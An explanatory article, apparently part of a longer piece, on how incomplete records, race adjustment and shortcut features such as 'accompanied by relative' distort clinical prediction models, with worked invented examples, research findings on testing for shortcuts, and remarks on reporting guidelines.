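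Ortega, Huq and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and facilitators of cancer genetic risk screening at community-based organizations*, held focus groups with 26 staff at four organisations serving Latinas in Washington, DC, and Virginia. Staff described families from places where people go to hospital only to die, so nobody knows which cancers the relatives had. Among American adults overall, fewer than a third know their family's cancer history very well, and a quarter have not discussed it with any biological relative, according to *Prevalence and Correlates of Family Cancer History Knowledge and Communication*.

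Gaps in health records differ between groups of patients. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) examined the EHRs of 522,105 primary care patients at two health systems. The table shows the share of patients whose records list a family history of cancer in structured fields.

| | Utah | New York |
|---|---|---|
| White patients | 42.8% | 33.8% |
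| Black patients | 17.3% | 24.4% |
| English speakers | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| Spanish speakers | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Some patients without an entry presumably have no cancer in the family, and clinicians may have recorded some answers in notes, which the study did not search. Chavez-Yenter and colleagues could not determine why entries were missing. They suggest that some patients know little about their relatives' illnesses, and that conversations through an interpreter may cover less.

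Missing entries affect who gets a referral. Software at both health systems selects patients for genetic evaluation using rules such as a close relative with breast cancer before age 45. *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation* (Harris, Bather and colleagues, 2025) studied these rules in the same patients, but had to exclude the 61% in Utah and 73% in New York with no cancer family history on record. The results suggest that the rules select only about 2% of all Black patients in Utah and 4% of all white patients, if we multiply the share of each group with a recorded history (from the table) by the share of those patients who met the criteria. The gap does not appear when patients without a recorded history are excluded, because 10.6% of the remaining Black patients and 10.0% of the remaining white patients met the criteria.

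### Colorectal cancer in the American South

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied how an unreliable family history affects a prediction. The data covered 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in 12 southeastern states, most of whom had joined a cancer study through community health centres between 2002 and 2009. Their family histories came from survey questions about cancer in their parents and full siblings, not from EHRs. The outcome was colorectal cancer within ten years, identified from follow-up surveys, cancer registries and death records.

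| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 53,805 | 24,031 |
| Reported a relative with colorectal cancer | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Didn't know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds ratio for a reported family history (95% confidence interval) | 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29) | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.38) |

The odds ratios account for age and compare people who reported an affected relative with everyone else, including those who didn't know. A reported family history predicted cancer in white but not Black participants. Black participants also reported fewer affected relatives, although they developed more colorectal cancer. Age may explain part of the difference in reporting, because 49% of Black and 38% of white participants were in their forties, and younger people tend to have younger relatives.

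The team then built two logistic regression models using the kinds of features in a US government risk tool, such as age, sex, past screening and smoking. The model without race used an odds ratio of 1.26 for everyone with a reported family history, which was too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. The other model added race and an interaction term, which lets the effect of family history differ by race:

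log odds = (other features) + 0.59 F + 0.32 B − 0.57 (F × B)

F is 1 for someone who reports an affected relative, and B is 1 for a Black participant. Compared with a white participant who reports no affected relative, a white participant who reports one has 1.80 times the odds of cancer, a Black participant who reports none has 1.38 times the odds, and a Black participant who reports one has 1.40 times the odds.

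The model without race predicted too little cancer among Black participants and too much among white participants. Adding race improved calibration for both groups, but neither model ranks people well, with an overall AUROC of 0.606 without race and 0.613 with it. Adding race had a larger effect on who would count as high-risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the people in the top half of predicted risk without race in the model and 74.4% with it. By the cohort's figures, they made up about 72% of the people who developed the cancer.

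### Equal risk, unequal records

An invented example shows how incomplete records can distort predictions. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a relative who has had cancer. The risk of cancer is 10% for those 200 people and 2% for everyone else, so 36 people in each group get cancer. The records list all of the affected relatives in group A but only a quarter of those in group B.

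| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an affected relative on record | 200 | 50 |
| Cancers among them | 20 (10%) | 5 (10%) |
| Everyone else | 800 | 950 |
| Cancers among them | 16 (2.0%) | 31 (3.3%) |
| Cancers predicted by a model trained on group A | 36 | 24 |
| Cancers predicted by a model trained on both groups | 41.5 | 30.5 |

A model trained only on group A is perfectly calibrated there but predicts a third too few cancers in group B. If it is trained on both groups without group membership as an input, its predictions are too high for A and too low for B. With group membership as an input, the model can assign the correct risks of 2.0% in A and 3.3% in B to people with no relative on record, and both predicted totals come to 36. It still can't identify the 150 people in group B whose affected relatives are missing from the records, so it predicts a risk of 3.3% for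 them when their actual risk is 10%.

This mechanism probably explains only part of the result in the southern cohort. In the invented example, a recorded relative still triples the risk in group B, whereas a reported relative made no difference for the cohort's Black participants. If half of the Black participants with an affected relative had not reported it, and nobody had reported one wrongly, an odds ratio of 1.74 would fall only to about 1.66. The odds of cancer among Black participants who reported no affected relative would also rise by only about 5%, compared with 38% in the adjusted model.

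Some participants may have mistaken a relative's other cancer for colorectal cancer. Families who know about a diagnosis may also have better access to care, including screening that removes growths before they become cancerous. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson say that other kinds of misreporting and missing variables could contribute. They attribute the higher baseline risk partly to unequal screening and access to care. The difference in predictive value remained when they accounted for education, income and insurance, and when they handled "don't know" answers differently. They conclude that unequal under-reporting is an important contributor. Checking a sample of reported relatives, and some unreported ones, against cancer registries would show how much under-reporting contributes.

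### The dispute over race in clinical algorithms

Many clinical formulas have adjusted for race, and some of these adjustments have done harm. One formula raised estimates of kidney function for Black patients by about 16%, as *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* recounts. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the broader objections that adjustment judges individuals by the average of their group and can make a social category look like a biological one. Some institutions have therefore removed race from their algorithms.

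Supporters of adjustment reply that removing race can also harm minority patients. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that a diabetes model without race or ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. Pierson argues in Technion Canada's *Considering Race In Colon Cancer Prediction Reduces Disparities* that omitting race amounts to pretending that family history is equally useful for everyone.

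However, better calibration may bring little practical benefit. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) estimates that adding race to a diabetes model is worth an average of $1.50 per person if screening costs $100. The gain is small because most people whose recommendations change are near the screening threshold, where the benefits and costs of screening are about equal.

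Adjustment can correct for a family history that is less reliable in one group, but only if the label is about equally reliable in both. Suppose doctors in the invented example find all 36 cancers in group A but only 24 in group B. A model that includes group as a feature will estimate that B's overall risk is a third lower, and the people whose cancers doctors already miss will get less screening. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson warn about biased labels, such as the spending used to train the care-management score. Their study uses cancer registries and death records, which reduce this problem but can't include cancers that nobody diagnosed.

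A label based on doctors' decisions is even riskier. In *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025), a model predicted which children an emergency department would admit. A non-urgent triage score lowered the prediction more for Black and Hispanic children than for white children, and an emergency score raised it more for white children. That may reflect differences in how staff assigned the scores, in whom doctors admitted, or in how ill the children were. Whichever explanation is right, a model predicts admissions better if it reproduces the pattern.

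Adjustment also makes predictions worse for some of the patients it is meant to help. In the adjusted colorectal cancer model, a Black man whose father had the disease gets almost the same prediction as an otherwise identical Black man who reports no affected relative, and lower odds than a white man with an affected father. If the first man's father had a confirmed diagnosis, that prediction is probably too low. The model averages over everyone who gave the same answer, including any who were mistaken, so a doctor who knows the father's diagnosis is reliable should not use the prediction to dismiss the family history.

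### Race in notes that don't mention it

Deleting a race column or explicit mentions of race also doesn't fully remove race from a model's inputs. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used nursing notes for about 58,000 Black and white patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. The researchers deleted explicit terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", and in the New York notes also place names that pointed to race. Models trained on the remaining text could still tell Black patients from white patients, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Also removing the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes lowered the AUROC only to 0.73.

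Some of the clues were illnesses that are more common in one group, such as sickle cell disease. Others reflected what nurses noticed or chose to write. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was white, possibly because nurses overlook skin damage on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients, while "family members" appeared in 14% and 22%, respectively. A dementia model that used "husband" as a sign of family involvement would therefore detect that involvement less often in married Black women.

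A single word is weak evidence of race, but several together can be much stronger. "Husband" is 1.28 times as common in the white women's notes, so finding it in a married woman's notes multiplies the odds that she is white by 1.28. Finding ten unrelated words with the same ratio would multiply the odds by about 12. If a treatment is more common among white patients, words that are more common in their notes will predict the treatment and get positive weights, even if the model never calculates anyone's race. The race latents that the sparse autoencoders found show similar associations inside language models.

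To demonstrate the effect, Adam and colleagues simulated a treatment that doctors gave less often to eligible Black patients than to equally eligible white patients. They trained a model to predict this treatment from the redacted notes of 4,028 patients and an indicator of who was eligible. When the treatment rates differed by 10 percentage points, the model's recommendations differed by about 3 points. When the rates differed by 30 points, the recommendations differed by nearly 10. The exact figures depend on the simulation's design, in which the researchers assigned eligibility at random and race was the only patient characteristic that affected treatment.

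People reading the notes are unlikely to notice the problem. When 42 physicians guessed the race of ten patients from redacted notes, they were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. An auditor therefore can't rule out that a model treats groups differently just by looking at its most important words. To compare the model's results by race, the auditor needs the race field that the developers removed from the inputs.

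### Suicide-risk models that already included race

Giving a model access to race does not guarantee that it works equally well for everyone. Coley and colleagues (2021) developed two models to predict suicide within 90 days of an outpatient mental health visit. They used records of nearly 14 million visits by 1.4 million patients at seven American health systems. Race and ethnicity were among the features, alongside diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier visits and answers to a depression questionnaire. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) reports these AUROCs:

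| Patients' recorded race or ethnicity | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Not recorded | 0.640 | 0.676 |

A random forest averages many decision trees and can learn that a feature matters more in one group than in another. The team expected it to be more accurate across groups than logistic regression, but it was not. The differences between groups would matter in a clinic. The 5% of visits that one model rated as riskiest included nearly half of the visits by white patients that preceded a suicide, but only about 7% of those by Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021).

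The researchers offered several explanations. Barriers to mental health care may leave less information in these patients' records, and doctors may be less likely to diagnose and treat those who do get care. Both would make the features less informative. Officials may also have recorded some suicides as accidents, which would make the label wrong. Gregory Simon, a psychiatrist on the team, added that the sample may have been too small, and said the team could not tell which explanation was right. Only 65 of the 3,143 visits followed by a suicide were by Black patients and 21 by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, so sample size is a serious concern.

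Later results suggest that poor performance in these groups is avoidable. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* reports that a related model for suicide attempts reached an AUROC of 0.81 in a mostly American Indian population, although its predicted risks needed recalibration. In *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits*, a model performed similarly across racial and ethnic groups. Kaiser Permanente's Washington branch also found no such disparity in the suicide-attempt model it was using.

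Patients whose race was not recorded had the highest suicide rate in the 2021 study, at 5.7 per 10,000 visits compared with 2.7 for white patients. Walter Wilson, a psychiatrist who chaired a council on health disparities, asked whether these patients distrusted the health system or had too few visits for staff to record their race. In either case, the blank field would reflect the patient's contact with care, and adjusting for race could not correct for that.

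### Measuring access instead of race

Race is a crude stand-in for access to care, since many Black patients have good access and many white patients don't. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes a method for finding the individual factors that a demographic adjustment stands for. It identifies measured variables that explain the differences between groups, builds models without the demographic category, and compares them with adjusted models in familiar and new populations. The paper applies this method to lung function, but a developer could also use it to replace race in a cancer model with insurance, distance to a clinic or delayed care.

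Like the group label in the invented example, an access variable can correct an average without restoring what is missing from a person's record. This may be why Zink and colleagues gained little from adding an access indicator to their diabetes model but much more from adding conditions that patients reported themselves. The equivalent for family history is to ask everyone and record "no", "don't know" and "never asked" as separate answers. Ortega and colleagues report that the four community organisations completed 789 family-history questionnaires in the nine months after adopting a ten-question form, far more than in the nine months before. Asking everyone makes the answers more complete, but it can't reveal a relative's cancer that no doctor diagnosed.

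Recent comparisons of model performance by patients' insurance show mostly small gaps. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) found that AUROC differed by at most 0.030 between insurance groups and 0.011 between racial groups. The intensive care model described in *P-WIN deployment* had a sensitivity of 76% for children with private insurance and 71% for those on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Its sensitivity was 83% for white children and 57% for Black children (P = 0.07). The paper calls the model fair because no difference between groups was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a serious disparity.

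Insurance is also a poor guide to how complete a record is. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes a study of asthma models in which the error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others.

The readmission and intensive care evaluations do not compare patients by how often they had seen a doctor or whether they lived alone. Those comparisons would be more informative for a dementia model, since a woman with good insurance may still have nobody to notice that she is forgetting her medicines. They would also need an outcome that doesn't depend on seeking care.

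## Testing a suspect feature and deciding what to do with it

A hypothetical program reads older patients' notes and flags people who may have dementia. When its developers list the phrases that most raise a patient's score, "accompanied by relative" is near the top. The phrase could be a sign of decline, or it could mark people whose families push for a diagnosis. Five tests can help the developers find out which it is and whom it harms. The patients are also invented, but the studies of such tests are real.

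### Deleting the phrase and retraining

The quickest check is to delete the phrase from every note and run the trained model again. The more the scores change, the more the model depends on the phrase. A large change doesn't prove that the phrase is a shortcut, because deleting a legitimate predictor such as age would also change the scores.

Retraining the model on the shortened notes shows whether it can predict the label as well without the phrase. A lower AUROC means that the phrase carried information about the label that the rest of the notes lacked. But the label is a recorded diagnosis, so that information may be about who gets diagnosed rather than who is ill. An unchanged AUROC is even harder to interpret, because the retrained model may be using other words that carry the same information.

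Suppose 1,000 patients come with a relative and 1,000 come alone. As in the first worked example, 100 people in each group have the disease, and doctors diagnose 80 of them in the accompanied group and 40 in the unaccompanied group. A model that uses only the phrase has an AUROC of 0.59 against the recorded diagnoses. The developers then delete the phrase. Three other phrases, such as "family reports", each appear in 90% of accompanied patients' notes and 5% of unaccompanied patients' notes, independently of one another. A retrained model that looks for at least two of the three picks out 972 of the accompanied patients and only 7 of the unaccompanied ones. Its AUROC is still 0.59 against the recorded diagnoses and 0.5 against the disease itself.

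Developers can look for such stand-ins by training a second model to predict from the remaining text whether the patient came with someone. If it predicts well, the text still contains that information, just as nursing notes still contained information about race after Adam and colleagues deleted mentions of it. This test doesn't show whether the dementia model uses the information.

### Changing one phrase in a note

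To test whether the model uses the record of who came with the patient, the developers can make two copies of each note that differ only in whether the patient "attended alone" or "attended with daughter". If the average predicted risk is 12% for the first version and 19% for the second, the model uses the phrase. If the two risks are the same, the model is not using that wording but may still respond to "daughter says he gets lost" later in the note. Editing every mention of the daughter would cover those cues too, but it would also remove what she said about her father's memory, so the two notes would no longer describe the same case.

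An edit needs a control, because any change to the input can shift a prediction a little. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) tested models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They swapped the small left/right markers between positive and negative images, and also swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers changed the predictions significantly more than swapping the random patches. For the dementia notes, a suitable control would be a neutral phrase of similar length, such as "attended in the morning".

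It also helps to include a version that doesn't mention company. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) added one of 32 background details to 220 emergency records and asked GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, how urgent each case was. Each detail had a favourable and an unfavourable version. For about three-quarters of the details, the two versions led to significantly different urgency scores. For some, both versions moved the score in the same direction, so the model was reacting more to the topic than to what the sentence meant.

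Zhang's pair on living arrangements shows how hard it is to change only one thing. In one version the patient lives with family in a stable home, and in the other the patient lives alone in an assisted facility and has little daily contact with people. Someone in an assisted facility may well be frailer, so it isn't necessarily a mistake if the two versions get different scores.

Philip Jarrett and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing models' choices with what later happened to real patients. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the design of their study, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* that year. They paired emergency patients at Stanford and in Boston who seemed equally ill on arrival, then asked three open-source language models which of the two was more likely to deteriorate and should come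 first. Given neutral information, all three models chose the higher-risk patient much more often than chance would predict. The researchers then added details such as a history of frequent emergency visits.

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who later got worse as a frequent visitor switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. The effects varied a lot between models, so a hospital can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

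Frequent visits are a care-seeking feature, and their effect here is the opposite of the one in SPARRA, where past emergency visits raise the predicted risk. The language models may reflect the attitude of staff who take "frequent flyers" less seriously. The study shows that adding a detail about frequent visits can move a patient who is about to get worse down the queue. It can't show whether real frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, because the researchers added the detail themselves.

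Stigmatising wording did more damage than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of that difference may have a medical basis, because one pair contrasted "17 visits in the past 12 months" with "established patient with multiple chronic conditions", and chronic conditions are a good reason to see someone sooner.

### Matching patients on their use of care

Editing shows that a model uses a phrase, but not whether the phrase is a sign of disease. To find out, developers can compare patients who use care to a similar extent, such as those with the same number of visits and a relative living nearby. If dementia is still more common among the accompanied patients, the phrase probably reflects decline. If the difference disappears, the phrase mostly reflected access to care.

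Matching on visits can remove part of a true effect, just as adjusting for them can. Matching on accompaniment itself would be worse, because a phrase that is equally common in cases and controls can't help a model tell them apart, no matter how good a sign of dementia it is.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues used matching to test a neural network that detected fractures in hip X-rays. They had 23,602 images from 9,024 patients, and about 3% of the images showed a fracture. They tested the same network each time, varying only the patients.

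| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.78 |
| Fractures and randomly chosen controls | 0.77 |
| Controls matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Controls matched on all patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Controls also matched on hospital variables, such as scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

On the fully matched images, the network did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Image features also predicted the scanner almost perfectly, and predicted with an AUROC of 0.79 whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction. The network had apparently learned to recognise patients in whom doctors expect a fracture.

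Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another team's hip-fracture model to check whether matching makes the task too hard for any model. That model's AUROC stayed at 0.99, so a model that detects fractures can still perform well after matching. However, this test was less demanding because the second dataset recorded fewer variables to match on.

### Counting missed cases in each group

Next, the developers need to know which patients the feature puts at a disadvantage. Researchers examine everyone at the clinic, whether or not a doctor has suspected dementia, and find 100 patients with dementia in each group.

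| Invented results | Accompanied | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ill on examination | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the program | 70 | 40 |
| Already diagnosed | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged among the diagnosed | 64 (80%) | 30 (75%) |
| Not yet diagnosed | 20 | 60 |
| Flagged among the undiagnosed | 6 (30%) | 10 (17%) |

The program flags 110 of the 200 ill patients, an overall sensitivity of 55%, but sensitivity differs by 30 points between the groups. An audit that used only recorded diagnoses would have found a gap of 5 points, because it would have left out the 60 undiagnosed people who came alone.

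If one person in ten has dementia, the researchers have to examine about 1,000 people in each group to find 100 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 17 to 43 points with 100 cases per group, but would widen to about 1 to 59 points with 20 cases per group and the same percentages. A small audit that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair.

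A large gap doesn't prove that the phrase caused it. People who come alone may have thinner notes because nobody was there to describe their symptoms, and a model without the phrase would still miss these patients.

To test for this problem, Brown and colleagues gave each neural network a second task, such as predicting the patient's age from an X-ray, and used a training setting that either encouraged the network to encode age or discouraged it from doing so. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125, and checked whether the models that encoded age more strongly also had error rates that differed more by age. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with less fairness.

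| Task and attribute | Correlation | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| The same, with the age difference exaggerated | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| The same, with ages balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne, age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The acne model, which used skin images, was much less sensitive in older patients, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. Since the correlation of 0.18 was not significant, Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. They suggest that acne may look different in older people, or that the labels may be worse. But 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they count as a shortcut in the lung task, so the evidence for reaching different conclusions about the two tasks is weak. The method also detects only whether a shortcut is present, not how much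 harm it does.

To apply this test to the dementia program, the developers would train versions that encode accompaniment with varying strength. If the gap in sensitivity shrinks from 30 points to 10 as the encoding weakens, and overall accuracy does not fall, the phrase or its stand-ins were responsible. If the gap stays at 30 points, the developers would examine the thin notes instead.

### Trying another clinic or another year

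A shortcut should fail where the circumstances it depends on change. If the program does worse at a second clinic, something it relies on differs there, but that may be how dementia is coded or how old the patients are, rather than the shortcut. The developers can narrow this down by checking whether the errors are concentrated where the phrase has become more or less common.

If the program does equally well, the shortcut may work there too, because relatives bring patients to appointments in most places. DeGrave and colleagues saw both outcomes in their COVID-19 models. They trained one set on positive images largely from scientific publications and negative images from a single American hospital. These models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Using simpler models or a stricter definition of a positive image did not help.

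Some of the remaining performance was suspect too. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images. A model could therefore use these features as shortcuts and still pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

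The most useful second site for testing the dementia program is one where patients bring someone for a different reason, such as a clinic that asks every patient to do so. Moving the cut-off to before doctors show any suspicion, as Kamran and colleagues did for sepsis, changes the test conditions in a similar way.

The clinic's request would also help show what the phrase means. In the invented population of 2,000, doctors normally diagnose 120 people. If having a relative present leads doctors to diagnose 80% of cases, that number should rise to 160 when every patient brings one. If relatives normally come because the patient is declining, and doctors already find nearly all cases, the number should stay near 120. A result in between would suggest that both explanations are partly right. Patients with no one to bring would need separate attention, since the program is most likely to miss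 them.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

All five tests start with a suspect feature, and many developers look for one using explanation methods, which are meant to show why a trained model made its predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. The first highlights the important parts of an image, the second measures how much the model depends on a concept that the user names, and the third lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

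To test methods for explaining a model's predictions, researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In one case they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so that a model could estimate a child's bone age from the tag. They then compared explanations of models that had learned a shortcut with explanations of models that had not. The methods could often confirm a visible shortcut such as the tag when it was known in advance, but they struggled with a blurred background even when it was known. When researchers looked only at images without the tag, as someone unaware of it might, the explanations did not reliably reveal the problem. Methods that highlight parts of an image also raised false alarms by marking the tag for models that did not use it.

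Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, then rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median was 3 with explanations from any of the three methods, so the explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the models. Among people who had been warned, only those using the concept method rejected the models, with a median rating of 2.

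Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether a computer could spot a faulty model from its explanations, even if people could not. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their explanations. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right for 71% to 89% of the models it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations that listed influential training examples were the most informative.

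So the explanations contain evidence of shortcuts. But the classifier had learned from dozens of models with the same planted flaw, and someone auditing a dementia model would not have such a collection. Cardozo and colleagues call for new techniques to make this evidence usable.

Both studies used images, where someone has to notice a shortcut before it can be named. A table of weights or a set of curves labels each feature, which is how the 1990s pneumonia team came across asthma without looking for it.

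Another approach is to search the data before training any model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool developed at Johns Hopkins University with the US Food and Drug Administration. It extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for medical images. G-AUDIT scores each recorded attribute on utility, which is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can infer the attribute from the images, notes or measurements. An attribute that scores high on both is a candidate shortcut.

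In 25,331 images of skin lesions, the year of collection and the original image height and width ranked highest, well above age, sex and skin colour. Image size probably indicates the camera or the clinic. The audit could still detect the original size after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. In 5,201 passages from health records, labelled for stigmatising language, the medical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks.

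In a dataset for predicting deaths in intensive care, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. Drenkow and colleagues estimate that relying on some attributes in the datasets they studied could lower a model's AUROC by about 0.2 in the worst case, if those attributes were no longer associated with the label.

A high ranking doesn't make an attribute a shortcut. Ventilator use is a care-process feature that is easy to detect in intensive care data, but patients on ventilators really are more likely to die. The tool can also rank only recorded attributes, so it would miss "accompanied by relative" if the clinic had no field for it. Drenkow and colleagues therefore describe the results as hypotheses for further testing.

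A model can also use clinicians' marks as a feature. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin cancer model that had learned to associate doctors' skin markings with malignant lesions. The model produced 40% more false positives on images with these markings.

### Keeping or removing the phrase

Given the mixed evidence from real dementia clinics, the tests will most likely show that "accompanied by relative" partly reflects decline and partly reflects family support. To decide whether to keep the phrase, the developers train a second version of the model without it or its stand-ins, and compare the two versions at the same number of false alarms.

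| Ill patients flagged (invented) | With the phrase | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accompanied | 70 | 58 |
| Alone | 40 | 48 |
| Total | 110 | 106 |
| Not yet diagnosed | 16 | 19 |

The case for keeping the phrase is that it helps find four more people with dementia. Some patients have few other signs in their notes, and ignoring a relative's presence could mean missing these patients. Brown and colleagues similarly argue that age and sex can improve a diagnosis when they are truly related to the disease. A visible phrase is also easier to monitor than a dozen proxies for it, which is why Caruana prefers to edit suspect terms after training.

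The argument against keeping the phrase is that the extra people the program finds with it are mostly known to their doctors already. Without the phrase, the program finds three more undiagnosed people, and the gap in sensitivity falls from 30 points to 10. A clinic that wants to find missed dementia should therefore remove it. A clinic that wants to estimate how many of its patients will need dementia services could reasonably keep it, as long as the estimate includes people without a diagnosis.

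Keeping the phrase can also mislead the doctor who reads the score. If a patient has a 10% risk before anyone considers the daughter, and her presence doubles the odds, the risk becomes 18%. A doctor who doesn't know that the score already accounts for the daughter may double the odds again and arrive at 31%. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this kind of double counting by combining the X-ray model's prediction with other facts about the patient as if they were independent. The combination had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image and the patient's details together. The loss was small, but AUROC would not reflect most of the exaggeration in the risks.

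### How little an extra feature can add

Developers often keep a doubtful feature because they expect to lose accuracy without it, but the loss may be tiny. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) built models to predict falls and related injuries within a year, using the records of 220,341 people aged 50 or over in the Lothian region of Scotland. They measured accuracy by the C-index, which is similar to AUROC but accounts for when each person falls. An AI tool recommended which features to drop and where to allow nonlinear effects or interactions.

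| Candidate features | Features dropped | C-index | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 15 | 0.719 | 0.962 |
| 409 | 304 | 0.722 | 0.952 |
| 409 | None | 0.713 | 0.846 |

Starting with 350 more candidates raised the C-index by only 0.003, well within the first model's 95% confidence interval of 0.708 to 0.731. Using all 409 features without pruning gave a lower C-index than the short list. It also worsened calibration, with a slope below 1, which means the predicted risks were too extreme.

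*A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* used Swedish national registers covering 3.5 million adults to predict hip fractures within a year. A model with 2,500 variables reached an AUROC of 0.89, and one with 35 variables reached 0.88.

These results weaken the argument that a model needs hundreds of features to be accurate, and a clinician can review 44 features one by one much more easily than 409. They don't show that any particular feature is harmless to remove, because removing a feature that matters greatly for one patient in a hundred will hardly change average accuracy.

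### Other remedies

Developers can fix a label that leaves out undiagnosed people by assessing the memory of a random sample of patients and training the model on the results. Deleting the phrase doesn't correct the label. Assessments cost far more than using diagnosis codes, so a clinic might train mostly on the codes and use the sample to correct and test the model. DeGrave and colleagues recommend a comparable change for COVID-19 models, which could predict how much evidence of the disease an X-ray shows instead of whether the patient tested positive.

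Better data could also separate the phrase's two meanings. Staff could ask every patient whether a relative lives nearby, why the relative came, and whether the patient now needs help they didn't need a year ago. The data would then distinguish a daughter who came because her father got lost from one who came to give him a lift.

Some developers rebalance the data they already have. When Brown and colleagues selected X-rays so that patients with and without fluid around the lungs had similar ages, the models became much fairer and the AUROC barely changed (0.882 before, 0.883 after). Training the network to encode less age information only halved the unfairness in the exaggerated dataset. Rebalancing may reduce performance more in the dementia program, because making accompaniment equally common among people with and without a diagnosis would discard any information it carries about decline.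 Suppressing latents in a text model, as CAST does, could also discard useful information.

If none of this is possible, the clinic can limit how it uses the program. It might use the scores to decide which accompanied patients to assess first, and offer a short memory test to everyone who comes alone. That would take more staff time, but people without family would no longer miss an assessment because of a low score.

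Whatever the clinic chooses, it should keep counting each month how many patients come with someone and how many in each group the program flags. A sudden change may mean a new form or visiting rule has altered the notes. These counts can't reveal missed cases, so the clinic also needs to examine a random sample of unflagged patients from time to time. Jarrett's team also recommends that hospitals test a triage model against past patients' outcomes before using it, and check whether psychiatric history or stigmatising language changes its advice.

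### What guidelines and laws require

Two sets of guidelines address many of these issues. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. It asks researchers to define each predictor and say how and when it was measured. It also asks them to explain their choice of outcome, say whether it was assessed consistently across sociodemographic groups, and report performance for key subgroups. To follow the checklist, a paper on the dementia program would have to define "accompanied by relative". But the researchers choose the subgroups, so they could report results by age and sex without comparing people who came alone with those who did not.

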